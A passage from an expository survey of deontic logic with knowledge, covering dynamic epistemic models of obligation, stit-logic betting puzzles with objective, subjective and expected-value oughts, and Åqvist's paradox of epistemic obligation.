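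The action model contains three events. In the first, Chiyo sees tails and leaves the coin alone. In the second, she sees heads and leaves it alone. In the third, which can occur whichever way the coin lay, she makes sure that it is heads. Chiyo can tell the three events apart, but Fumio cannot.

The update starts with four worlds, one for each combination of coin and bet, and produces eight pairs, two from each of the first two events and four from the third. In all four pairs that Chiyo cannot rule out, the coin is heads, so the bet on heads is correct and she ought to make it. Fumio cannot rule out any of the eight. In some of the best pairs, the coin is tails and the bet is on tails, so he still has no obligation to bet on heads. He doesn't know that Chiyo has one, though he knows that she ought to bet on whichever side is up.

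This story shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose each pair kept the rank of the world it came from. A world where the coin lay tails up and the bet was on tails was among the best at the start. After Chiyo turns the coin, that bet loses, but its pair would still rank among the best, so Chiyo would have no obligation to bet on heads. Cignarale's logic, which adds expected value to action models, can carry values over unchanged because its events do not alter any facts.

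### The promise and the accident

Driss has promised a friend to arrive at a party on time, and on the way he sees a car accident. The norms, from the most to the least important, are:

- there is no accident and Driss keeps his promise;
- there is no accident;
- there is no accident, or Driss saves the people in the car.

Suppose that Driss at first knows there has been no accident, and that his information set contains four worlds, one for each combination of keeping the promise or not and saving the people or not. He keeps the promise in the best worlds, so he ought to keep it. The accident is an event that makes "there is an accident" true in all four worlds. None of them now satisfies either of the first two norms, but those in which he saves the people satisfy the third. He therefore ought to save them and is no longer obliged to keep his promise.

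We could not have predicted this from a conditional obligation. While Driss knows that there is no accident, his information set contains no accident-worlds, so any claim about what holds in all of them is trivially true. It follows both that he ought to save the people if there is an accident and that he ought not to. Modelling the accident as an event avoids this problem because the event changes the world, whereas a condition only selects from worlds already in his information set.

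The norms also cancel the promise altogether, rather than just letting the rescue take precedence. If Driss can save everyone and still arrive on time, doing so ranks no better in the model than saving everyone and then skipping the party for no reason. Adding one more norm just above the last corrects this: there is no accident, or Driss saves the people and keeps his promise. He then ought to do both if he can, and to save the people if he cannot. How much of an old obligation remains depends on how finely the norms divide the bad cases.

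### What an agent ought to do on partial and on full information

Grossi and colleagues use the framework to define four kinds of obligation. Their example is a president who knows that a world war has begun but not whether it involves her country. In fact, an enemy has invaded by land but not by sea.

Her absolute obligations are those that hold unconditionally, given her present information. New information can remove them, unlike the obligations that Pacuit and colleagues call absolute. In the best of the worlds she cannot rule out, the war hasn't reached her country, so she has an absolute obligation to keep her country out of it. But the invasion has already happened, so she is obliged to do something that is no longer possible, which conflicts with even the weakest reading of "ought implies can".

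Philosophers generally use "prima facie obligation" to mean an obligation that a weightier one may override. Grossi and colleagues instead define it as one that would become absolute if the agent learned some true fact about what has happened so far. The president has a prima facie obligation to send the army, because she would have an absolute one if she learned of the invasion by land.

They add that she has a prima facie obligation to send both the army and the navy once she knows that the enemy has invaded by land and by sea. This doesn't fit their definition, which allows only true information, because nobody has invaded by sea. She instead has a conditional obligation to send both if the enemy has invaded by both land and sea. The definition also applies to only one fact at a time, so an obligation that takes two facts to trigger is not prima facie even when both are true.

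An all-things-considered obligation is one that would be absolute if the agent learned every relevant fact about what has happened. The president has an all-things-considered obligation to send the army and keep the navy at home. Before Ann calls, Uma has an all-things-considered obligation to treat Sam but not an absolute one. This difference resembles the earlier distinction between what she objectively ought to do and what she subjectively ought to do.

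Finally, an obligation to ensure q is safe if no true information can defeat it. Formally, q must be true in the actual world, and if q is true in a world in the agent's information set, it must also be true in every world in the set that is at least as good. These conditions suffice because the actual world stays in the agent's information set when she learns something true. The best remaining worlds are at least as good as the actual one, so q is true in them too.

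The first clause is a problem because it means that an agent has a safe obligation only if she fulfils it. After Ann's call, no further fact about Sam's illness could excuse Uma in this model, yet her obligation to treat him isn't safe if she is going to neglect him. The problem doesn't appear in the paper's own example, the president's obligation to protect her civilians, because she protects them in every world of the model. A better definition would replace the first clause with the requirement that, whatever the agent learns about what has happened so far, she can never rule out every world in which q is true. The second clause would then guarantee that the obligation survives, and Uma could violate a safe obligation.

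### Translating obligations into statements about knowledge

The logic has a complete set of axioms because every formula about obligations and events can be translated into an equivalent one that mentions only facts and knowledge. The translation first removes the obligations, using an idea that Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger published in the 1950s. They read "it ought to be that q" as "necessarily, if all obligations are met, then q". For Grossi and colleagues, Oᵢ(q | p) is equivalent to Kᵢ(b → q), where b states that the actual world is among the best p-worlds in i's information set.

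Given the norms, b can be defined without deontic vocabulary. When some norm is satisfied, b is true if p is true and the agent knows that p is false wherever a more important norm is satisfied. When no norm is satisfied, b is true if p is true and the agent knows that p is false wherever any norm is satisfied. For Uma, with no condition, b means that Sam is well, or that Uma knows he is ill and treats him, or that she knows he is ill and knows she won't treat him.

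Reduction axioms then remove the events. An event followed by a conjunction is equivalent to the event followed by each conjunct separately, and negation has a similar rule. The rule for knowledge is more complicated because the agent may be unsure which event occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), if an event can occur, an agent knows q after it if she knows beforehand that q would be true after every event she could not distinguish from it. Each rule moves the event operator inward until it reaches a simple fact such as "Sam is ill", where the event's precondition and postcondition replace the operator.

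Applied to "after Ann announces that Sam is ill, Uma ought to treat him", the procedure gives a formula that simplifies to

ill → ¬Kᵤ(ill → ¬treats).

In words, if Sam is ill, then Uma cannot rule out that he is ill and she treats him. This is the right condition because the announcement leaves only worlds in which he is ill, and if she treats him in any of these, she treats him in the best of them. Standard epistemic logic has complete axioms for formulas of this kind, and the larger logic inherits them. But the definition of b refers to particular norms, so every priority structure has its own axiom system. The logic can describe Uma learning that Sam is ill, but not a medical council changing her duties.

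### "Given p" and "after learning p"

In many cases, Oᵢ(q | p) can correctly be read as a prediction that if i learns p, then i ought to ensure q. This reading is correct when neither q nor any of the norms mentions knowledge and someone truthfully and publicly announces p. The announcement removes the worlds where p is false from i's information set and leaves the others in the same order, with the same facts. The best remaining worlds are therefore exactly the best p-worlds of the old set, so q is obligatory given p if and only if it is obligatory after the announcement.

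This holds even if p is about ignorance. Let p be "Sam is ill and Uma doesn't know it", a type of sentence named after G. E. Moore. Given p, Uma ought to treat Sam, and if Ann announces p, Uma ought to treat him afterwards. Epistemic detachment could not have produced this obligation, because Uma cannot know p. She would have to know both that Sam is ill and that she doesn't know it. Ann's announcement is true when she makes it but becomes false as soon as Uma hears it, because Uma then knows that Sam is ill.

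The match fails when q is about knowledge. Let q be "Uma doesn't know that Sam is ill". It is true in every p-world, so it is obligatory given p. After p is announced, Uma knows in every remaining world that Sam is ill, so q is false in all of them and is not obligatory. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (2008) makes the corresponding point that believing q given p means believing, after learning p, that q was true before p was learned. If the norms don't mention knowledge, the exact rule for obligations is that, after a truthful announcement of p, i ought to ensure q if and only if, given p, it ought to be that q would be true after the announcement.

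The priority structures of Grossi and colleagues allow norms that mention knowledge, and these norms cause a more important failure. Suppose the only norm is that Uma either knows whether Sam is ill or rings his doorbell to ask. She doesn't know, so the norm is satisfied only in the worlds where she rings. She therefore ought to ring, both unconditionally and given that Sam is ill. Now Ann tells her that he is ill. Uma knows this in every remaining world, so the norm is satisfied in all of them and she no longer has an obligation to ring.

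The conditional obligation leads to the wrong prediction because the announcement has changed which worlds satisfy the norm, even though neither "Sam is ill" nor "Uma rings the doorbell" mentions knowledge. Epistemic detachment remains valid because it applies to a single moment, and the conditional obligation to ring disappears along with the unconditional one. A duty to find out will often behave like this, because getting the required information ends the duty.

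## What an agent can knowingly do: the betting puzzles in stit logic

In the story of Uma and Sam, Uma lacks only knowledge of a fact. Once she knows that Sam is ill, she can treat him. But a doctor may know that a patient is bleeding without knowing how to stop it. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) uses this contrast to distinguish the logic of Pacuit and colleagues from stit logics of knowledge, which deal with what an agent knows how to bring about. In his view, the doctor still ought to stop the bleeding, but she is excused because she doesn't know how.

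Horty's ought, ⊙[i]p, depends only on how the agent's choices compare at the moment she is actually in. The obvious way to add knowledge is to put K in front, so that K⊙[i]p means the agent knows she ought to see to it that p. Horty and Pacuit devised three betting puzzles in which this formula does not capture what she ought to do given what she knows.

### Three bets on a coin

A coin lies on a table under a cup, and Nikolai has to act without seeing which side is up. The value of a history is the number of euros he ends up with. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, give the puzzles these payoffs:

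| Puzzle | Nikolai's choice | Coin is heads | Coin is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 5 | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| | Refrain | 5 | 5 |
| Safe 10 | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Refrain | 10 | 10 |
| Forced bet | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |

Each column is a separate moment, and Nikolai cannot tell which of the two he is in. We determine what he ought to do in Horty's sense by looking at one column at a time. We then check whether the answer is the same in both columns to see whether he knows what he ought to do.

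Suppose the agent can refrain from betting and receive a certain 5 euros. If the coin is heads, his only optimal choice is to bet on heads, and if it is tails, his only optimal choice is to bet on tails. Under Horty's ought, he therefore ought to see to it that he gambles in either case, so he knows that he has this obligation. Yet he has no good reason to prefer a bet to the certain 5 euros. If the two sides are equally likely, either bet is also worth 5 on average. Raising the safe payment to 9, as in the miners' case, would not change the obligation to gamble or his knowledge of it.

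With the safe 10, the error is the opposite one. Refraining can never turn out worse than betting and may turn out better, so Nikolai ought to refrain. On Horty's definition, he ought to refrain if the coin is tails. But if it is heads, betting and refraining both yield 10, so both are optimal and he has no obligation to do either. Since he can't rule out heads, he does not know that he ought to refrain.

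In the forced bet, Nikolai ought to win whichever side is up, because in each column his only optimal choice is the winning one. He therefore knows that he ought to win. He is also able to win in the sense that ◇[i]p expresses, since one of his choices guarantees it. But he cannot win knowingly, because he does not know which choice that is. Uma was in the same position when she knew that Sam should get the right treatment but not which treatment was right. It is true that Nikolai knows he ought to win, but this knowledge does not help him choose.

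The definitions in the two previous sections don't handle all of these cases either. The 2006 definition of a good action avoids the mistake about the safe 5 because it applies to particular actions. Neither bet is good in both columns, so Nikolai has no knowledge-based obligation to make either one. But the definition fails with the safe 10. If the coin is heads, he bets in one of the best continuations, so refraining isn't good there and he can't know that it is. Su's definition fails in both cases. It makes gambling obligatory with the safe 5, because Nikolai gambles in all the best worlds in his information set. It doesn't make refraining obligatory with the safe 10, because he bets and wins in at least one of the best worlds.

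### The same action at two different moments

A choice in a stit model is a set of histories through one moment. Betting on heads when the coin is heads and betting on heads when it is tails are therefore two separate choices, and nothing in the model marks them as the same type of action.

Horty and Pacuit's models also put every history through both moments into a single information set, so Nikolai does not know which bet he is making. This makes it hard to say what he is able to do. Suppose that in the forced bet he has peeked under the cup and seen heads. He can now win in a sense he could not before, and a formula for this kind of ability should be true after the peek and false without it.

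Two formulas are natural candidates for expressing what he can knowingly do. K◇[i]p means that he knows that some choice of his guarantees p. When p is winning, this is true in both cases, because even without the peek he knows that one of the bets will win. ◇K[i]p means that he could make a choice and know that it guarantees p. This is false in both cases, because even after the peek his information set contains the history in which he bets on tails and loses.

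Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, solve this problem by adding action types. An action type is a repeatable kind of action, such as betting on heads, and the choices at particular moments are its instances, or tokens. The model labels each choice with its type, and each type corresponds to a single choice at any moment where the agent can perform it. An agent must have the same types available at any two moments the agent cannot tell apart.

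The labels let us define a new operator, [i kstit]p, where "k" stands for knowledge. The formula [i kstit]p is true if p is true in every history that passes through a moment the agent can't tell from the present one and in which the agent performs the same type of action there as now. The formula ◇[i kstit]p then expresses the kind of ability we were after. If Nikolai has seen that the coin is heads, betting on heads wins at the only moment he considers possible, so he is able to win. If he hasn't looked, each type of bet loses at one of the two moments he considers possible, so he is not able to win in this sense.

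### Ranking types of action

Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) uses the same labels to define an ought. As Ramírez Abarca presents the account, it ranks types of action, whereas Horty's earlier theory ranked choices. One type is at least as good as another if, at every moment the agent cannot tell from the present one, every history that results from performing the first is at least as good as every history that results from performing the other. It is better if the converse does not also hold. A type is optimal if no available type is better. The agent has an epistemic ought to see to it that p when, at every one of these moments, p is true in every history in which the agent performs an optimal type.

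This gives acceptable results for all three puzzles:

- With the safe 5, each bet beats refraining in one column and loses to it in the other, and the same is true of the two bets compared with each other. All three types are optimal, and Nikolai has no epistemic ought to gamble.
- With the safe 10, refraining does as well as betting if the coin is heads and better if it is tails. Refraining is the only optimal type, so he ought to refrain.
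- In the forced bet, neither type is better than the other. Each of them loses in one column, so he has no epistemic ought to win.

The repair has several technical drawbacks. Horty and Pacuit require that if an agent cannot tell two moments apart, it also cannot tell any history through one from any history through the other. They impose this condition so that the kstit operator obeys the laws of S5, but it also makes Kp → □p valid, so an agent can know, in the sense of K, only what is already settled. While Nikolai bets on heads, he cannot know in this sense that he is doing so. Only the kstit operator can express that knowledge, so the logic needs two operators for knowledge.

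It is also unclear whether the logic has a complete set of axioms. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that it would take infinitely many axioms to state that an agent has the same types available at moments it cannot distinguish. But given the condition on histories just described, the single axiom ◇[i kstit]p → K◇[i]p is enough. It means that an agent with the epistemic ability to see to it that p knows that one of its choices guarantees p. Even so, in 2023 Ramírez Abarca still listed a complete axiom system for the logic of Horty's epistemic oughts as an open problem.

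Another defect, unrelated to ignorance, is that the ranking of types compares all the histories of one type with all the histories of another, without sorting them by what other agents choose at the same time. Horty's dominance ordering was meant to improve on this cruder test. In the example of Uma and Ann, the test ranks no choice above any other, so all three types are optimal, including doing nothing. Uma therefore has no epistemic ought to see to it that a doctor examines Sam, even though she knows he is ill.

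### A subjective ought without labels

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca instead change what goes into an information set. In their models, a situation is a moment together with one history through it, and the history determines what the agent is doing. Nikolai cannot see the coin, but he knows which bet he is making, so his information sets should separate situations in which he acts differently. In the safe 5 he has three information sets, one each for betting on heads, betting on tails and refraining. Each contains one situation in which the coin is heads and one in which it is tails.

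The sets themselves now determine which choices match, so labels are unnecessary. A choice's counterpart at another moment is the set of all histories there that the agent cannot distinguish from at least one history in the choice. If the coin is heads and Nikolai bets on heads, his choice's counterpart at the tails moment is the losing bet on heads. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca call these counterparts epistemic clusters.

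They then lift the dominance ordering from choices to counterparts. In the version that allows for other agents, a choice L′ is subjectively at least as good as a choice L when the following holds at every moment the agent cannot tell from the present one. For each combination of choices by the others, every history in the counterpart of L′ is at least as good as every history in the counterpart of L. The relation is strict if it does not also hold in reverse, and a choice is subjectively optimal if no alternative is strictly better. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that p, written ⊙ₛ[i]p, when p is true throughout the counterparts of every subjectively optimal choice. (This assumes finitely many choices. The authors have a more complicated definition that covers infinitely many.)

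Because this version sorts histories by what the others choose, it keeps Uma's obligation to see to it that a doctor examines Sam.

Nikolai's payoffs are the same as before, and so are the results. When the safe payoff is 5, it is not true that he subjectively ought to gamble. When the safe payoff is 10, he subjectively ought to refrain. When he is forced to bet, it is not true that he subjectively ought to win. The objective oughts that caused the puzzles remain true. When the safe payoff is 5, he knows that he objectively ought to gamble, but on this account that means only that the best available choice, whichever it is, is a bet.

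In a variant of the forced bet, Nikolai may also refrain from betting. The 2019 paper by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen lists refraining among his subjectively optimal choices there. But betting on heads strictly dominates refraining, because the bet pays 10 or 0 and refraining always pays 0. Ramírez Abarca corrects this in his thesis and notes that Nikolai therefore subjectively ought to gamble, although he still has no subjective ought to win.

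### Two conditions on what agents know

The definition works as intended only if the information sets meet two conditions. Under the own-action condition, an information set that contains a history also contains every other history in the same choice of the agent. This corresponds to the axiom Kp → [i]p, which means that an agent's present choice guarantees everything the agent knows. The axiom holds even for ordinary settled facts, because a settled fact is true on every history through the moment, so every choice guarantees it in the Chellas sense.

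The condition excludes knowledge of what others are choosing at the same time. If Uma visits Sam while Ann goes out, Uma's choice is also compatible with Ann's staying in, so Uma cannot know that Ann is going out. If she knew, she would have a reason to send a colleague instead, because that is worth 6 when Ann is out and a visit is worth only 4. The logic does not allow obligations that rest on such knowledge.

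The other condition is uniformity. If an agent cannot tell a situation at one moment from a situation at another, then every history through the first moment must have a counterpart through the second. The matching axiom is

◇Kp → K◇p.

In words, if the agent could come to know p by some choice, then it knows that p is possible. Suppose that Nikolai has a choice by which he would know p. By uniformity, that choice has a counterpart at every moment he cannot rule out, and p is true under each counterpart, because otherwise he would not know p by making the choice. So p is possible at all of these moments, and K◇p holds. With p replaced by [i]p, the axiom implies that an agent who can knowingly see to something also knows that seeing to it is within its power.

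Suppose we drop uniformity in the safe 5 and the bank, unknown to Nikolai, accepts bets on heads only when the coin is heads. Betting on heads then has no counterpart at the tails moment. There are no histories to compare there, so the comparison is trivially satisfied and only the heads column counts. Betting on heads comes out better than both alternatives, so Nikolai subjectively ought to bet on heads if the coin is heads. He has no such obligation if it is tails, so his subjective obligations would depend on the state of the coin, which he cannot see.

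Redescribing the options usually restores uniformity, which may otherwise seem unrealistic because people are often unsure what their options are. For example, whichever side is up, Nikolai can *ask* to bet on heads, and the model can give a refused request its own value. Pacuit and colleagues similarly counted flipping the switch, rather than turning on the light, as an action.

Information sets of this kind contain what an agent knows while acting, including what it is doing. Before choosing, the agent knows p if and only if it knows p whatever it chooses, which is written □Kp. Given uniformity and the own-action condition, □Kp is equivalent to K□p, so before acting an agent knows exactly the things it knows to be settled.

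### The principles, and why neither ought implies the other

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give these axioms for the subjective ought, in addition to closure under implications that themselves ought to hold:

- K□p → ⊙ₛ[i]p: whatever the agent knows to be settled, it subjectively ought to see to.
- ⊙ₛ[i]p → ⊙ₛ[i]Kp: what the agent subjectively ought to see to, it ought to see to in such a way that it knows p.
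- ⊙ₛ[i]p → ◇Kp: if the agent subjectively ought to see to it that p, it has a choice on which it would know p.
- ⊙ₛ[i]p → K□⊙ₛ[i]p: an agent who has a subjective obligation knows that it has it, whatever it chooses.

The axiom about what is settled is similar to Su's principle that whatever an agent knows is obligatory, but milder. It implies that the coin's having two sides is trivially obligatory, but it creates no duties that anyone could violate.

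The axiom ⊙ₛ[i]p → ⊙ₛ[i]Kp requires very little, although it resembles a duty to find something out. With the safe 10, Nikolai subjectively ought to refrain, so he also ought to see to it that he knows he is refraining. He meets this second obligation simply by refraining, without having to look under the cup.

The principle that a subjective ought implies an ability to act knowingly follows from the axiom with ◇Kp. By the own-action condition, an agent who knows p also knows that it is seeing to it that p, so we obtain

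⊙ₛ[i]p → ◇K[i]p.

We can also prove this directly. An agent with finitely many choices has at least one that is subjectively optimal. If ⊙ₛ[i]p is true, then p is true throughout the counterparts of that choice. If the agent made this choice, every situation it could not rule out would lie in one of these counterparts, so it would know p. The corresponding principle for Horty's ought is false because, in the forced bet, Nikolai objectively ought to win but cannot do so knowingly.

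The forced bet therefore also shows that an objective ought does not imply a subjective one. The converse implication fails too. Suppose that refraining guarantees Nikolai 10 and that the coin is heads. He subjectively ought to refrain, because he cannot rule out losing a bet. But he has no objective obligation to refrain, since betting on heads would also pay 10.

Neither ought implies the other, but Ramírez Abarca proves that no agent can be objectively obliged to see to it that p and subjectively obliged to see to it that not-p. The reason is that some choice is always optimal in both senses. If an objectively optimal choice is not subjectively optimal, then some subjectively optimal choice dominates it across all the moments the agent considers possible. The actual moment is one of these, so the dominating choice is at least as good there and must be objectively optimal too.

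Ramírez Abarca regards this consistency as desirable, but it has a serious drawback. If the safe payment were 9 euros instead of 5, most people would say that Nikolai, given what he knows, ought to take it. Objectively, however, he ought to gamble whichever side is up. The theorem rules out a subjective ought to refrain because it would contradict that objective ought. The logic solves the puzzle in the sense that it correctly makes it false that he subjectively ought to gamble, but it cannot also make it true that he subjectively ought to refrain. A better definition of dominance would not remove this limitation, because any subjective ought that agrees with Horty's in this way will have it.

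Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove that their system is complete, but for a wider class of models than the one they use for the puzzles. In the wider class, each history has two values, one for objective oughts and one for subjective oughts, and the two need not be related. They admit that they have no philosophical reason for using two values and did so to make the proof work.

When each history has two unrelated values, one objective and one subjective, an agent can be objectively obliged to see to p and subjectively obliged to see to not-p. This happens, for example, when one of two choices has the higher objective value and the other has the higher subjective value. The axioms are sound for these models, so they cannot yield the consistency principle, which is valid when each history has only one value. The 2019 system is therefore incomplete for the intended models. In the thesis, Ramírez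 Abarca gives separate complete systems for the objective and the subjective ought, each with a single value per history, and describes a complete system for the combined logic as an open problem.

### Whether action types are necessary

Horty and Pacuit hold that a theory of what agents can knowingly do has to include action types. But Hein Duijf and co-authors proved in 2021 that stit logic can express the same notion of ability without them, and Ramírez Abarca extends their result to oughts. The proof turns any model with action types that meets Horty's conditions into one without them. It changes only the information sets, keeping the moments, histories, choices and values as they are. Two situations stay in the same information set if the agent could not tell them apart before and performs the same type of action in both.

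For the safe 5, this takes the single large information set in Horty's model and splits it into the three smaller ones described above. The operators then translate as follows:

| With action types | Without action types |
|---|---|
| [i kstit]p | Kp |
| Kp | □Kp |
| ◇[i kstit]p (epistemic ability) | ◇Kp, equivalent here to ◇K[i]p |
| Horty's epistemic ought that p | ⊙ₛ[i]p |

A formula is true in the old model exactly when its translation is true in the new one. The last row is correct only if the subjective ordering leaves out the columns for other agents, as Horty's does. The formula ◇K[i]p now correctly separates the bettor who has peeked from the one who has not. It failed to do so before because of the choice of information sets.

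This shows that the logic does not need labels to evaluate what agents can do or ought to do, but a modeller may still need the idea of the same action at different moments. The translation uses the labels to redraw the information sets, and someone who builds a model without labels has to decide directly which situations belong together. A modeller who groups the winning bet on heads with the losing bet on heads, and not with the losing bet on tails, makes the same judgement that the labels record.

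Even so, there is a good case for using the information sets to record which choices count as the same. Any two choices can be given the same label, and nothing in a labelled model explains why they should share it. In a model that uses information sets instead, two choices count as the same because the agent, while making one, cannot tell whether it is making the other. Sameness then depends on what the agent can tell apart, which is what matters for practical knowledge.

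The models without labels are also more general. In Horty's logic an agent always knows which type of action it is performing. But someone in a dark room might press one of two buttons without being able to feel which. The two presses are different choices with different effects. Each type picks out only one choice at a moment, so the presses need different labels, and in Horty's logic she would know which button she had pressed. Without labels, a single information set can contain both presses. The drawback is that the language then has no terms for kinds of action. It can express that Nikolai sees to it that he has bet on heads, but only with a proposition that describes the outcome.

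### Beliefs and expected value

Both repairs rest on dominance, so neither takes account of how likely the coin is to be heads. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add belief to the logic and interpret it using probability measures. They define a doxastic ought, one that depends on belief, by the rule that the agent should maximise expected value. They also give the logic a sound and complete set of axioms and show that an algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid. Cignarale's later logic uses the same rule but treats all the situations an agent cannot rule out as equally likely, whereas Ramírez Abarca and Broersen let the probabilities differ.

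Suppose Nikolai thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the coin is heads. A bet on heads then has an expected value of 7, and a bet on tails has an expected value of 3. In the safe 5 he ought to bet on heads, and in the safe 10 he ought to refrain. In the forced bet he ought to bet on heads, but he still has no obligation to win, because betting on heads does not guarantee a win. If he thinks both sides are equally likely, all three choices in the safe 5 have an expected value of 5, and he has no obligation to gamble or to refrain.

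Here the size of the safe payment matters. If refraining pays 9, Nikolai ought to refrain unless he gives one side of the coin a probability of at least 90 per cent. This answer, which dominance could not provide, contradicts the objective ought, since he objectively ought to gamble. The doxastic ought can contradict the objective one even where nobody would recommend caution. If he ought to bet on heads because he thinks heads is likelier, but the coin is tails, he objectively ought to bet on tails.

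Ramírez Abarca notes that an ought based on expected value can also conflict with the subjective ought. With a single scale of values, this can happen only if the probabilities depend on what the agent chooses. Otherwise, a choice that does at least as well in every possible case also has at least as high an expected value, so some choice is again optimal in both senses. The probabilities do depend on the choice in Horty's student example, where dominance reasoning favoured slacking and expected value favoured work.

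Dominance uses only the order of the values, but the extension also requires as inputs their sizes and a probability for every possibility that bears on the choice. An agent whose probabilities are badly wrong will have correspondingly bad doxastic obligations.

Expected value can also fail to give an obligation where dominance does. Suppose that in the safe 10 Nikolai gives heads a probability of 100 per cent, although his evidence doesn't rule out tails. Betting and refraining both have an expected value of 10, so he has no doxastic obligation to refrain. Subjectively he still ought to refrain, since he does just as well if the coin lands heads and better if it lands tails. To keep this obligation, one could first select the choices with the highest expected value and then discard any that another of them dominates.

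## Obligations to know something, and the paradox they produce

Knowledge helps determine what an agent ought to do, but some duties are themselves duties to know something. A bank guard ought to know whether there is a robbery at his bank, and a hospital ought to know how its patients are. The obvious formula for such a duty is OKp, meaning that the agent ought to know p. In 1967 the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist showed that this formula has an absurd consequence in Standard Deontic Logic.

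### Åqvist's paradox

McNamara (2010), in *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, presents the paradox with a bank guard called Jones. Let r be "a robbery is under way at the bank", and let K stand for "Jones knows that".

1. r: a robbery is under way.
2. OKr: Jones ought to know that a robbery is under way.
3. Kr → r: if Jones knows that there is a robbery, there is one.
4. OKr → Or: this follows from line 3, because obligation is closed under logical consequence.
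5. Or: there ought to be a robbery. This follows from lines 2 and 4.

The derivation never uses line 1, which is included only because nobody would assert line 2 unless there were a robbery. The derivation depends on two premises, that knowledge implies truth and that obligation is closed under consequence. Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, presents the problem as a contradiction. It seems consistent to say that there is a robbery, that Jones ought to know this, and that there ought not to be a robbery. But line 5 contradicts the last claim, since a thing and its opposite cannot both be obligatory. According to Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Åqvist's own example was a husband who ought to know that his wife is committing adultery.

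In the possible-worlds semantics, OKr is true only if Jones knows of a robbery in every best world. The best worlds presumably contain no robberies, so the semantics makes OKr false rather than making robbery a good thing. But OKr is then false however careless Jones is, which leaves us with no formula for the duty he is neglecting.

The paradox resembles an older one about the Good Samaritan, who ought to help a man whom robbers have injured. He can help an injured man only if there is one, so by closure it ought to be that robbers have injured the man. We can avoid this conclusion by stating the injury outside the obligation: robbers have injured a man, and the Samaritan ought to help *him*. *Good samaritans and Castañeda's system of deontic logic* (1986) treats Åqvist's paradox as a strengthened version of this one. It is harder to do the same with the robbery in Jones's obligation, because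 the robbery is what he has to know about.

### Giving up closure, or moving the truth condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the paradox among the puzzles about closure, along with the Good Samaritan and Ross's letter. Dropping closure would dispose of all three, but it requires dropping one of two other principles as well. The first is that logically equivalent statements are always obligatory together, and the second is that a duty to do two things includes a duty to do each. Since Kr is logically equivalent to Kr ∧ r, OKr gives O(Kr ∧ r) by the first principle, which gives Or again by the second. Both principles are hard to do without. The second, for example, lets us infer that Jones ought to ring the alarm if he ought to ring the alarm and lock the vault.

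Li adds a requirement that most of the literature overlooks. Nobody can know something false, so if "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to know something false. This gives the principle OKp → p, which Standard Deontic Logic lacks. But if we simply add it, disaster follows in any logic where Kp implies KKp:

1. OKKp → Kp is an instance of the new principle.
2. Kp and KKp are equivalent, so OKp and OKKp are equivalent too.
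3. Therefore OKp → Kp, which means that everybody already knows whatever they ought to know.

The proof uses the substitution of equivalents but not closure, so giving up closure alone doesn't block it.

Li instead follows a suggestion by Risto Hilpinen and treats knowledge as true belief, with only the belief inside the obligation. OKr is then true when there is actually a robbery and Jones believes in every best world that there is one. The semantics uses two worlds at once, so r can be evaluated in the actual world and Jones's belief in an ideal one. On this reading OKp → p is valid, but OKp → Op and OKp → Kp are not.

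But the best world in Li's own model is odd, because Jones believes there is a robbery when there is none. O¬r and OBr are both true in that model (B stands for what Jones believes), so Jones ought to believe *falsely* that a robbery is under way, which is hardly better than the conclusion that there ought to be a robbery.

### Making the duty conditional on the robbery

Perhaps Jones's duty is only that, if there is a robbery, he ought to know about it. With Hansson's conditional this is O(Kr | r), which is true when Jones knows of the robbery in the best worlds that contain one. Closure then yields only O(r | r), which is true by Hansson's definition in any case and implies nothing about whether there ought to be a robbery.

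The difficulty comes when we apply the conditional to an actual robbery. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer discuss two kinds of conditional obligation that logicians introduced to deal with a different paradox, about what people ought to do once they have broken a duty. They conclude that each kind captures only part of what "ought" means, and Jones's case supports this. If r and O(Kr | r) together imply OKr, closure gives us Or again. If they don't, as with Hansson's conditional, Jones never acquires an unconditional duty to know, even with the robbers in front of him.

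Su's version does worse because it compares only the worlds in the agent's information set, and what Jones knows is the same in all of them. If he can't tell whether there is a robbery, Kr is false in all of these worlds, including the best ones with a robbery, so it isn't true that he ought to know of the robbery given that there is one. He has this conditional duty only if he already knows whether there is a robbery, so he can never violate it. To express a duty to know, a logic has to compare the agent's situation with others in which he is better informed, and Su's information sets exclude those.

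### Knowing whether there is a robbery

A more natural description of a guard's job is that he should know *whether* there is a robbery. Write Wr for "Kr or K¬r". The duty is then OWr. Jones can know whether there is a robbery when there is none, so Wr implies neither r nor ¬r, and closure has nothing objectionable to work on. A model with four worlds confirms this:

| World | Is there a robbery? | Does Jones know whether there is? |
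|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No |

Jones can tell every pair of worlds apart except 3 and 4. Let world 4 be the actual world and world 1 the only best world. Wr is true in world 1, so OWr is true, but r is false there, so Or is false. An obligation to know whether p therefore doesn't make p obligatory, even when closure and the truth of knowledge both hold. Jones also fails in his duty, since Wr is false in world 4.

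This version still fails Li's test. In world 1 Jones knows that there is no robbery, so OK¬r is true. So in world 4 he ought to know that there is no robbery, although there is one. The same thing happens in every model where OWr and O¬r are both true, because in the best worlds there is no robbery and Jones knows whether there is one, so he knows that there isn't.

The mistake is to use a single set of best worlds for the robbers' duties and the guard's. World 1 is best because nobody robs the bank and Jones is alert, but Jones is responsible only for being alert. If we count as best every world in which *Jones* does what he should, the best worlds are 1 and 2. Wr is true in both, so he ought to know whether there is a robbery. In world 1 he knows that there is no robbery, and in world 2 he knows that there is one, so neither OKr nor OK¬r is true. Nor does he have a duty that there be a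 robbery or that there be none. The robbers' duty needs a separate set of best worlds. This repair works well, provided that the "ought" belongs to somebody's role.

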